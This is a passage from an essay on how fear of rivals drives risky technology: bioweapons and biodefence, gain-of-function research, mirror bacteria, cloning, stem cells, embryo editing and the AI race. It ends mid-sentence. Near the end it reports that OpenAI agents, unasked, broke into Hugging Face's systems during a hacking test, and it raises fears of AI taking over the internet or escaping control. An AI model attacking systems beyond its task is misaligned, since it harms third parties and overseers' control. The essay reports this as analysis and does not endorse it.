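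This case is also hard to explain under the compulsion reading. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and Moscow had to keep this one secret once it had signed the convention. According to Leitenberg, the delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, which left Europe and China as targets. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the two historians could not determine the programme's purpose.

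American restraint did not reduce the Soviet effort, so premise 2 held. But premise 3 seems to have failed, because the United States lost little by lacking weapons that the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union never used them in a war, and Nixon's reliance on nuclear retaliation was never tested. The people known to have died from the Soviet program were Soviet citizens, at least 68 of whom were killed in 1979 when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

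This was partly luck. American intelligence on the programme was poor for most of its existence, and NATO countries had hardly any protection against the altered germs. A government that renounces a weapon still has good reason to study how to defend against it.

### Defence that looks like attack

Scale is the best clue to what a biological programme is for. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet programme was too large for any reasonable protective purpose. Leitenberg writes that Soviet reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order, which is far more than anyone would need to test a vaccine.

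A small programme gives outsiders much less evidence to judge by. The political scientist Van Evera points out in his lecture notes, *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*, that no clear signature separates a weapons programme from peaceful biology. He adds that a country may have to develop an attack in order to test its defence against it, which creates a repeating cycle of defensive and offensive work.

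Three American projects showed how far a country could go along that path while calling its work defensive. The New York Times disclosed them on 4 September 2001:

- The CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, without putting live germs in it.
- The Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It produced only harmless bacteria.
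- The Pentagon also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Each project had a sensible purpose, but the United States had not reported them in the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange, and American officials disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal. The convention allows protective work with germs, but its clause on weapons designed to spread them makes no such exception. If the CIA had found a Russian laboratory building bomblets, it would almost certainly not have accepted that they were for research.

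The history of the bomblets resembles Van Evera's treadmill. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one Soviet bomblet was very similar to an American design that the United States had declassified in the 1970s. The CIA, which copied a Soviet bomblet to learn how to defend against it, may therefore have been studying a weapon derived from an American design.

Six weeks before the disclosure, the United States had rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. Negotiators had worked on it since 1995. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. The United States objected, as quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would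 put national security and business secrets at risk.

The first part of that objection has some merit. An inspector who finds a researcher growing a dangerous germ still does not know why, and a cheat can remove the evidence from a small laboratory before a visit, so a clean report might give false confidence. But inspectors would have had a much better chance of noticing a program like Biopreparat, which had dozens of sites and far more production capacity than any vaccine required. The protocol could also have helped honest countries, because their laboratories would have alarmed others less if inspectors could visit them.

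Secret biodefence is a drawback of the American position. Governments hide such work partly to avoid showing an enemy where their defences are weak, which is reasonable. But a rival that discovers it will probably suspect a weapons programme and may begin counter-research, as in the earlier numerical example.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Fort Detrick had also been the headquarters of the offensive programme before 1969. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

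The FBI relied partly on genetic tests that linked the spores to a flask that Ivins kept. More than a hundred people had access to material from the flask, but the FBI said it had ruled out everyone except Ivins. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 Congress's auditors criticised the statistics behind the tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted he could have made the powder without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government eventually cleared him and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

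These are good reasons to doubt that Ivins was guilty, but weaker reasons to doubt that the anthrax had some connection with defensive research, because the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories used to test vaccines.

If the FBI was right, the letters are very strong evidence that defensive research can be dangerous. Investigators believed that Ivins feared for the future of his vaccine work and hoped an attack would revive support for it. On that account, a defensive programme supplied the weapon, the expertise and the motive, with no foreign rival involved. After the attacks, American spending on civilian biodefence rose from a few hundred million dollars a year to several billion. That paid for better vaccines and drugs, but also put many more people in contact with dangerous germs.

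### Making germs worse in order to prepare for them

In the dispute over enhanced pathogens, the feared threat usually comes from nature rather than from a human rival. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately showed that modified versions of H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people.

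An American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave key details out of the two papers, then reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions. It backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both came out that year. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year to give governments time to consider the rules.

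Supporters of the research argue that viruses such as H5N1 are already mutating naturally in billions of birds, without any safety precautions. Before 2011, some virologists thought that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. The studies gave governments a reason to take the threat seriously, and gave people monitoring wild viruses some mutations to look for. A country that learns which viruses are close to causing a pandemic can prepare vaccines in advance.

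Opponents reply that an accident could cause the kind of pandemic the researchers want to prevent. The H1N1 flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to a strain from the 1950s, and probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Opponents also doubt the benefits, because the same mutation can behave differently in another strain, surveillance of wild viruses is patchy, and researchers can learn much of what they need from weakened viruses or isolated parts of them.

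The two sides disagree enormously about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Tom Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 10 million people, even the lower figure would mean an average of 1,000 deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier, using figures for his own laboratory and its precautions, calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is hard to believe because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen errors, which often cause accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate relies on the accident record of other laboratories, many of them less careful than Fouchier's.

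Nature does not react to what a laboratory does, so premise 5 is not a worry there. The argument then depends on premise 4, which requires the knowledge to save more lives than the work puts at risk. The case for vaccines and surveillance is much easier to make. Premise 5 is a worry with people, because a published method might help someone who wants to cause harm, and a government might suspect that another country's work on enhanced viruses is really about weapons.

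In October 2014 the American government paused funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Three mishaps at federal laboratories that year had shaken confidence. Workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a sample of mild flu turned out to contain H5N1, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. Officials sent only a handful of projects for review in the system's first five years.

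Covid-19 made the dispute much more political. The virus first appeared in Wuhan, which has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. The United States had helped fund some of that laboratory's work. Whether the virus came from the laboratory or from animals remains unresolved.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could cause serious harm by making a germ more infectious, more deadly or harder to treat. The order ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such work in the United States until the White House produced a new policy, which the order required within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, asked scientists to identify affected projects, and that summer it suspended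 dozens of them, including some on tuberculosis. The White House missed its September deadline for the policy.

Many scientists agree with the aim of the order but complain that the definition is too vague. Researchers routinely study drug resistance in tuberculosis, for instance, because patients already have resistant infections. A pause that covers such work gives up real protection, while a narrow rule that nobody enforces does little about the few experiments that could start a pandemic. An American pause also leaves other countries free to continue. It still reduces the risk of a laboratory accident, even if no other country follows, because risky laboratories abroad don't make an accident in an American one any less likely.

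### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form for its proteins and the same form for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but biologists have made mirror versions of some proteins, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

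In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror infection. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacterial numbers down might not recognise them either. The scientists thought making mirror bacteria would take at least a decade and a lot of money. They asked researchers not to try to make them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

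Some of them had been working towards this goal themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had hoped to build a mirror cell but stopped when she understood the risks. The law predicts that scientists in her position will carry on for fear that somebody else will get there first. However, they gave up something that was still far off, so they have not yet faced much temptation. They also had to publicise the idea to warn against it, the difficulty Frisch and Peierls hoped to avoid through secrecy.

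Some sceptics doubt that the danger is so great. They argue that a mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong form for it. The *Science* group replied that it might survive on nutrients that have no left or right form. Nobody can test this by releasing a mirror bacterium, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

Since then, the debate has largely been about how close researchers can safely come to making a mirror bacterium. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror medicines far more cheaply than chemists can. It would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to building a mirror cell. Some scientists would stop before building a mirror ribosome, while others think this limit would block valuable medicines to prevent something still many steps away.

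Research on countermeasures raises the same question. Developing crops that might resist mirror bacteria, drugs that might work against them, or ways to detect mirror molecules brings nobody much closer to making the bacteria. Developing mirror viruses that could infect and kill the bacteria is more worrying, because it might require much of the same machinery as making the bacteria.

Researchers can partly avoid Van Evera's treadmill here. A drug should affect a mirror bacterium in the same way that the drug's mirror image affects an ordinary one, so they can test many candidate drugs without making any mirror life. These tests cannot show how a mirror infection would develop in an ordinary human body, or whether a drug would work fast enough to save the patient. Finding that out for certain would require a mirror bacterium.

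## Fear of falling behind without a threat: human cloning and stem cells

If a foreign laboratory clones a child, or cures diabetes with cells from embryos, people in other countries are no less safe. Their governments may still fear losing scientists, money or prestige, and such fears lead countries to try to keep up. In cloning and stem cell research, many people favoured restraint for moral reasons while laboratories abroad continued the work. These cases therefore show the effect those fears can have without a threat to safety.

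### One technique, two uses

To clone an animal, a biologist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. An electric pulse or a chemical then makes the egg start dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. Within a week it becomes a ball of about a hundred cells.

If a doctor transfers this embryo to a womb, it may grow into a child with almost the same DNA as the person who supplied the body cell. A scientist can instead take out the inner cells, which destroys the embryo, and grow them in a dish as embryonic stem cells. These can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept because it would carry the patient's own DNA.

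Cloning for research and cloning to produce a child share every step until the embryo is transferred to a uterus, so an outsider who finds a cloned embryo in a laboratory cannot tell what it is for. The same problem of distinguishability divided people who agreed that nobody should clone a child over whether to allow cloning for research.

### Why nobody has cloned a child

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and a congressman introduced a bill to outlaw it. Congress has never passed such a law. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey by opponents of all human cloning, describes the split that prevented one. Some members wanted to ban the creation of any cloned embryo, while others wanted to ban only the transfer of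 cloned embryos to a womb, so that research could continue. The House of Representatives passed the broad ban by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected the narrow ban by 213 votes to 204.

The United Nations split in the same way. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning children in 2001, and hardly any country defended the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others would accept only a treaty against all human cloning, which Britain, Belgium and others refused to sign. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, India and South Korea voted against it.

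Meanwhile, in 2001, Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, announced that they would clone children for infertile couples. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl. Its founders belonged to the Raëlians, a religious movement which teaches that extraterrestrials created humanity. Clonaid promised DNA tests but never produced them, and nobody has confirmed the birth of any cloned child.

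For a few weeks, though, governments could not be certain that Clonaid was lying. Politicians called for a ban, and the House passed its bill for the second time two months later. Under the law of following-the-evil, one would expect somebody to have responded with a cloning programme.

The danger of cloning explains much of the restraint. The Scottish team needed 277 eggs to get one living lamb, and cloned animals often die before birth or soon after it. Monkeys proved even harder to clone. In 2010 a group in Oregon reported losing a cloned monkey pregnancy after 81 days. In January 2018 Chinese scientists reported the birth of two healthy monkeys cloned from the cells of a fetus, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 females. Trying this with women would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce very sick children. The danger has not stopped companies from selling cloned dogs, cats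 and horses, but people hold back from cloning humans because they will not take the same risks with a child.

There is also little demand for human cloning. Few parents want a copy of someone, though a pet owner may want the same dog again. Most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or a donor.

Legal bans explain less, at least in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, said in 1998 that it would refuse, on safety grounds, to permit anyone to clone a child. But in the mid-2010s more than half the states had no law on cloning, and people like Antinori were willing to look for a country that would let them work.

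Fear of professional disgrace is the hardest explanation to measure. Embryologists skilled enough to clone a person would risk their careers by doing so. Clonaid had no scientific reputation to protect, but it probably lacked the skill.

Danger and lack of demand probably mattered most, because they apply even where there is no law. The case therefore does not show that people can resist something they badly want. It is even consistent with premise 1 of the argument for following, that someone will pursue the technology, since a few people tried, or said they had. But nobody followed them, because a country without cloned children has lost no talent, money or prestige.

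### The case against using embryos

Cloning for research had much more to offer, but many people still opposed it. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) reports that all 17 members wanted to ban cloning to produce children. Seven would have permitted cloning for research with regulation, seven would have banned it and three wanted a moratorium. The ten who favoured a ban or a moratorium together recommended a four-year moratorium, which Congress never enacted.

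Most of those who wanted a ban thought it immoral to create a human embryo for a purpose that does not benefit it and requires its destruction. They saw an embryo as a human life at its earliest stage, and thought that potential benefits to others did not justify killing it. Some members also thought that society would harm itself if it got used to treating the beginnings of human life as a natural resource. Others worried that research would create a supply of cloned embryos, making it easier to attempt a pregnancy, and doubted that anyone could enforce a ban that applied only to transferring them to a womb.

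Opponents also objected that the narrow ban would force scientists to destroy cloned embryos or keep them frozen for ever, because it would let them create the embryos but not transfer them to a womb. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian on the council, wrote that this would create a class of human beings whom the law required people to destroy.

The members who favoured research replied that it might help millions of patients, and that nobody could discover its value without doing it. They thought embryos deserved special respect, which scientists could show by accepting strict limits, such as never growing one for more than 14 days.

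Supporters of research warned that leading scientists would emigrate. The members who wanted a moratorium answered that the vast majority would stay, pointing to Michigan and Germany, where biotechnology was thriving despite bans on all human cloning. They added that the threat of scientists leaving would be a poor basis for such an important moral decision.

That last reply shows a limit of the law. In the assurance game, a side holds back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. Someone who believes that destroying embryos is wrong does not need that trust, because in their view it would be wrong for Americans to do it even if the British were doing it too. Premise 2, that our restraint will not change what others do, could be true and still give this person no reason to join in. Rotblat's old teacher in Warsaw took a similar view of the atomic bomb, saying that he would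 never work on one himself.

### Whether stem cell research moved abroad

Most embryonic stem cells come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, so the wider dispute over stem cells did not depend on cloning. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used company money because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President Bush decided that the government would fund research on existing stem cell lines (stocks of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not on new ones. He put no limits on private or state funding.

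Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) describe this as a compromise in *Growing Stem Cells*. It gave scientists their first clear route to federal money for such work but restricted which cells they could use with it. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, so few were useful for treating patients. Scientists who also used private money to work on newer lines had to set up a separate laboratory for them.

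Many researchers said America would fall behind. In 2001 Britain became the first country to explicitly permit cloning for research. Singapore was recruiting foreign biologists, and its official advisers recommended in 2002 that it allow research cloning case by case. The Daily Northwestern's *Stem cell scientists may look overseas* (2002) reported fears of a "reverse brain drain" across the Atlantic. The usual example was Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist who left San Francisco for Cambridge. In *Scientists Worry About Bush Stem Cell Policy*, he compared Bush's stem cell policy to a promise to reach the moon using only existing rockets. But he had decided to leave before Bush announced it, because political uncertainty threatened his research.

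Research in South Korea then seemed to prove the point. Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported in 2004 that his team had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that it had made 11 stem cell lines matched to patients. His university investigated and found that he had fabricated the results, and the journal *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some from paid donors and some from women who worked in his laboratory.

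For nearly two years, anyone who wanted America to catch up with South Korea was worrying about a lead that did not exist. The physicists who feared a German bomb had made a similar mistake, but they were guessing about a secret programme, while Hwang had published his claims in a leading journal. An American group, led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon, was the first to obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo, in 2013.

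Furman and colleagues measured how much American research suffered. They counted how often later papers from the United States and from other countries cited the main papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy. They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was equally new but that the policy did not affect. The comparison helps separate the policy's effect from other changes in those years, such as the spread of science to more countries.

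American output was 35 to 40% below the level Furman and colleagues would have expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Output at elite universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers written with foreign partners than for purely American ones. Furman and colleagues infer that the elite universities found other money, and that some Americans continued their research by collaborating with people in less restrictive countries. Research could therefore move abroad without American scientists emigrating.

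The evidence that scientists emigrated is weak. Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, surveyed American stem cell scientists in 2006. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his finding that they were significantly more likely to have received recent job offers than biomedical scientists in less contentious fields. But BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* reports that too few of the offers came from abroad for Levine to draw firm conclusions, and the offers don't show whether anyone moved. Addresses on published papers, which do track moves, show that a larger share of relocating embryonic stem cell scientists went abroad in 2003, but the rise was small enough to be chance and soon reversed. The council members who predicted that most scientists would stay seem to have been right, although Bush's limits were milder than the moratorium they wanted.

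BioEdge also mentions that Australians were worried about losing scientists to the United States, while even Britain, the country that Americans feared, had lost some to Singapore. A government that hears about a brain drain should ask how many scientists arrived as well as how many left.

In November 2004, California voters responded to the federal limits by approving Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion to stem cell research over ten years. Lawsuits held up the money until 2006, so it cannot explain why American research had begun to recover in 2004. But it probably affected where scientists went. About 5% of the embryonic stem cell scientists who moved to a new city in 2003 chose California. That share rose to about 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%. *Policy considerations for states supporting stem cell research* (Levine, 2008) also found that stem cell scientists strongly preferred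 states with permissive policies.

Several other states then set up smaller funds. Much of the competition people had expected between countries therefore took place inside the United States, where scientists could avoid the limits on federal funding without emigrating.

### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells very like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his group and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells. Scientists could now make patient-matched stem cells without eggs or embryos, and most lost interest in cloning for this purpose. The political conflict eased, although researchers kept using embryonic cells. President Obama widened federal funding for that work in 2009.

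Supporters of Bush's policy claimed that his restraint had pushed scientists towards a better method. They had some grounds for this, because the President's Council had hoped in 2002 that a moratorium would give researchers the time and incentive to find alternatives. Thomson disagreed in a newspaper article he wrote with Alan Leshner, who headed a large American scientific society. They argued that the discovery had depended on embryonic stem cell research and that the funding limits had held it back.

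Thomson's position is stronger. Researchers used embryonic cells to help choose which genes to try, and they checked that the method had worked by comparing the new cells with embryonic ones. In addition, Yamanaka worked in Japan, where the American limits did not apply.

But other kinds of restraint may deserve some credit. Yamanaka has said that he once looked at an embryo through a microscope, thought of his daughters and felt that there must be another way. According to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*, Japan's rules were permissive in theory about many ethically controversial sources of stem cells, but the approval process reportedly hampered the work. It is impossible to say how much either mattered, but they suggest an option missing from the argument for following, which is to look for a substitute that makes the disputed technology less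 necessary.

### Edited embryos

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. Fertility clinics already had a reliable way to stop a father from passing on HIV, so the girls had little to gain. The editing might also have caused harmful mutations, which the twins could pass on to their own children. A third edited baby was born in 2019.

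This time the first mover really had succeeded, with a cheap tool that many laboratories had. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies too, but the Russian health ministry called it premature and there is no sign that he went ahead. No other births of gene-edited babies have come to light. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo in a womb.

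In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on gene-edited babies. They asked governments to pledge not to allow them for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, as long as it first gave public notice and consulted others. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Neither proposal has become a binding agreement.

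John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, led the team that went to Mexico to produce the "three-parent" baby born in 2016. His patient was a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria are small structures that power the cell and carry a little DNA of their own. The team moved the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, and fertilised it with her husband's sperm. Zhang wanted to use the technique and was looking for a place that would let him, so he was not a reluctant follower. Britain had legalised the technique under licence in 2015.

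Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three companies, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing in 2025. According to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, compared the company's project to the atomic bomb in its likely effect on technology and society, and the company's name comes from that comparison. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics.

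In September 2026 Tie showed NPR reporters around her company's New York laboratory for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Her scientists extract stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases, and test whether their editing tools can correct the mutations. American law does not let the FDA consider an experiment that would lead to a pregnancy. Tie hopes to collect enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to change the law. She told NPR that it is unethical not to pursue a technology that can be proven safe and can help hundreds of millions of people. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release, but says he has no part in the company.

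Her critics object to the plan for different reasons. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, worries that the company will rush, make a mistake and set back a field that might one day help people. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks that companies like this are really interested in improving babies, though Tie denies that this is true of her. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules, much as Zhang went to Mexico.

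It is unclear whether these companies are following anyone. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos for research, told Undark that for six years he saw no sign that people wanted to take the technique to patients. Then, in 2025, more than one company appeared. He doubts the timing is a coincidence. But the companies all had the same reason to start at about the same time, because newer tools change DNA more precisely than He Jiankui's did. Investors may also fear missing out, which would be a form of keeping up. Even so, Tie wants the technology for its own sake, so the law does not explain why she is developing it.

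### Governments that gave way and governments that did not

Germany is the clearest example of a reluctant government that followed. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned scientists from making stem cell lines from embryos and let them import only lines that existed by 1 January 2002. In 2008 parliament moved that date to 1 May 2007 to keep German scientists internationally competitive, according to The New Atlantis. It also stopped treating German scientists as criminals for using embryonic stem cells abroad. Lawmakers gave their scientists better material without giving up their principle, since they kept the ban on making new lines in Germany. But the change rewarded foreign laboratories for destroying embryos, which Germany would not do itself.

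Australia moved further, from banning all human cloning in 2002 to allowing cloning for research in 2006. It may have done this to keep up with other countries, but a change of mind about embryos would have had the same result, so the dates alone are weak evidence that it feared falling behind.

Other governments faced the same competitors but still restricted the research. Norway prohibited research on embryos in 2003 and Italy in 2004, when Britain and Singapore were already moving ahead. In 2004, France adopted a compromise that allowed some research but barred scientists from creating embryos for it, and it renewed the compromise in 2011.

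The American states that copied California were also trying to keep up, but most had no obvious wish to hold back. Zhang and the editing companies had no obvious wish to either, and wanted to use the technology. Only Germany, and perhaps Australia, favoured restraint and then gave some of it up because of what others were doing.

The pressure to keep up was probably weak because falling behind did little lasting harm. American stem cell research lost ground for two or three years and then recovered most of it. By contrast, Frisch and Peierls could not have told the British government in 1940 that it would have time to catch up if Germany built an atomic bomb first.

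## Artificial intelligence: laboratories and states that warn and build

Many people who build AI think that, unlike the stem cell scientists, they would have no chance to catch up if they fell behind, because a powerful enough system might give its owner a lasting advantage or escape human control. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay that AI surpassing human intelligence could do civilisation-level damage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also called the transition to such AI inevitable. Anthropic was already building some of the world's most powerful models.

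### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email about AI (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-like pay.

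Altman asserted premise 1, that someone will pursue the technology, and premise 2, that restraint will not change that. He had better grounds for premise 1 than Frisch and Peierls did, because Google had openly bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before. But he gave no reason for premise 3, that Google's sole possession would be worse than shared possession. He also wanted the new laboratory to be first, so his comparison was "better us than them".

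OpenAI's founders did plan some restraint. In November 2015, Altman proposed that its bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI later published. Altman, Musk and their co-founders announced OpenAI the following month.

Musk later left OpenAI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July he launched a competitor, xAI. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a version that served human interests.

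Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He explains their reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on people's choices rather than being fixed, so when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters a great deal. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy. It can also attract the best recruits through responsible practices, which gives its competitors a reason to adopt them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks Anthropic could make the overall risk lower in this way than if the company did not exist.

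His main evidence is an anecdote about hiring. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

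Altman's argument requires that one laboratory's restraint has no effect on the others, while Amodei's requires that one laboratory's example has a large effect. Both could be right about different measures. A safety practice that attracts recruits costs little and may pay for itself, but a company that slows down may lose customers and its place in the field. Inexpensive practices should therefore spread between companies more easily than expensive ones.

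### Whether each new laboratory adds a competitor

Critics say that people who feared an AI race kept founding laboratories that joined it. OpenAI was meant to counter Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and one of OpenAI's founders started xAI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes a disaster more likely.

Amodei partly admits this, writing that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can still pull others upwards, though less strongly. thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore inducing its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, when it could have had much of the benefit from second place.

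The laboratories answer that the competitors would have come anyway. Meta and several Chinese companies, which were not founded out of fear of AI, have built powerful models, so the field would be crowded even without OpenAI and Anthropic. But it might not have become crowded as early. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to rush out its own chatbot and brought a great deal of money into the field.

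Anthropic had trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one a few months later. This supports premise 2 only weakly, because rivals cannot match a company's restraint if they don't know about it.

### Would they stop if their rivals did?

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping or pausing AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on a rival, so the other two would still apply if China stopped developing AI.

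thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant, and presumes that he would not. Amodei does promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. thezvi objects that he never explains how he would find this out. That matters a great deal if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can yet control such AI.

Altman has mixed motives too. In November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

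So neither man fits the law if it is about whether to build AI, but they fit it better if it is about how fast, since both say they want to go more slowly than competition allows. In 2026 their companies had several chances to slow down.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original promise had applied whatever competitors did. This is one of the clearest examples of the law in the industry, because a company that had committed itself to holding back was no longer willing to do so alone.

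In July, staff at AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on their own to complete a task) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack it. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and moved resources into safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

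Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the companies had not formally agreed to slow down or to refrain from overtaking.

On 12 September Amodei published a longer argument for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He recalled that in 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Two things had since changed his mind. AI was helping to build its successors, he wrote, and this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

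He proposed three steps:

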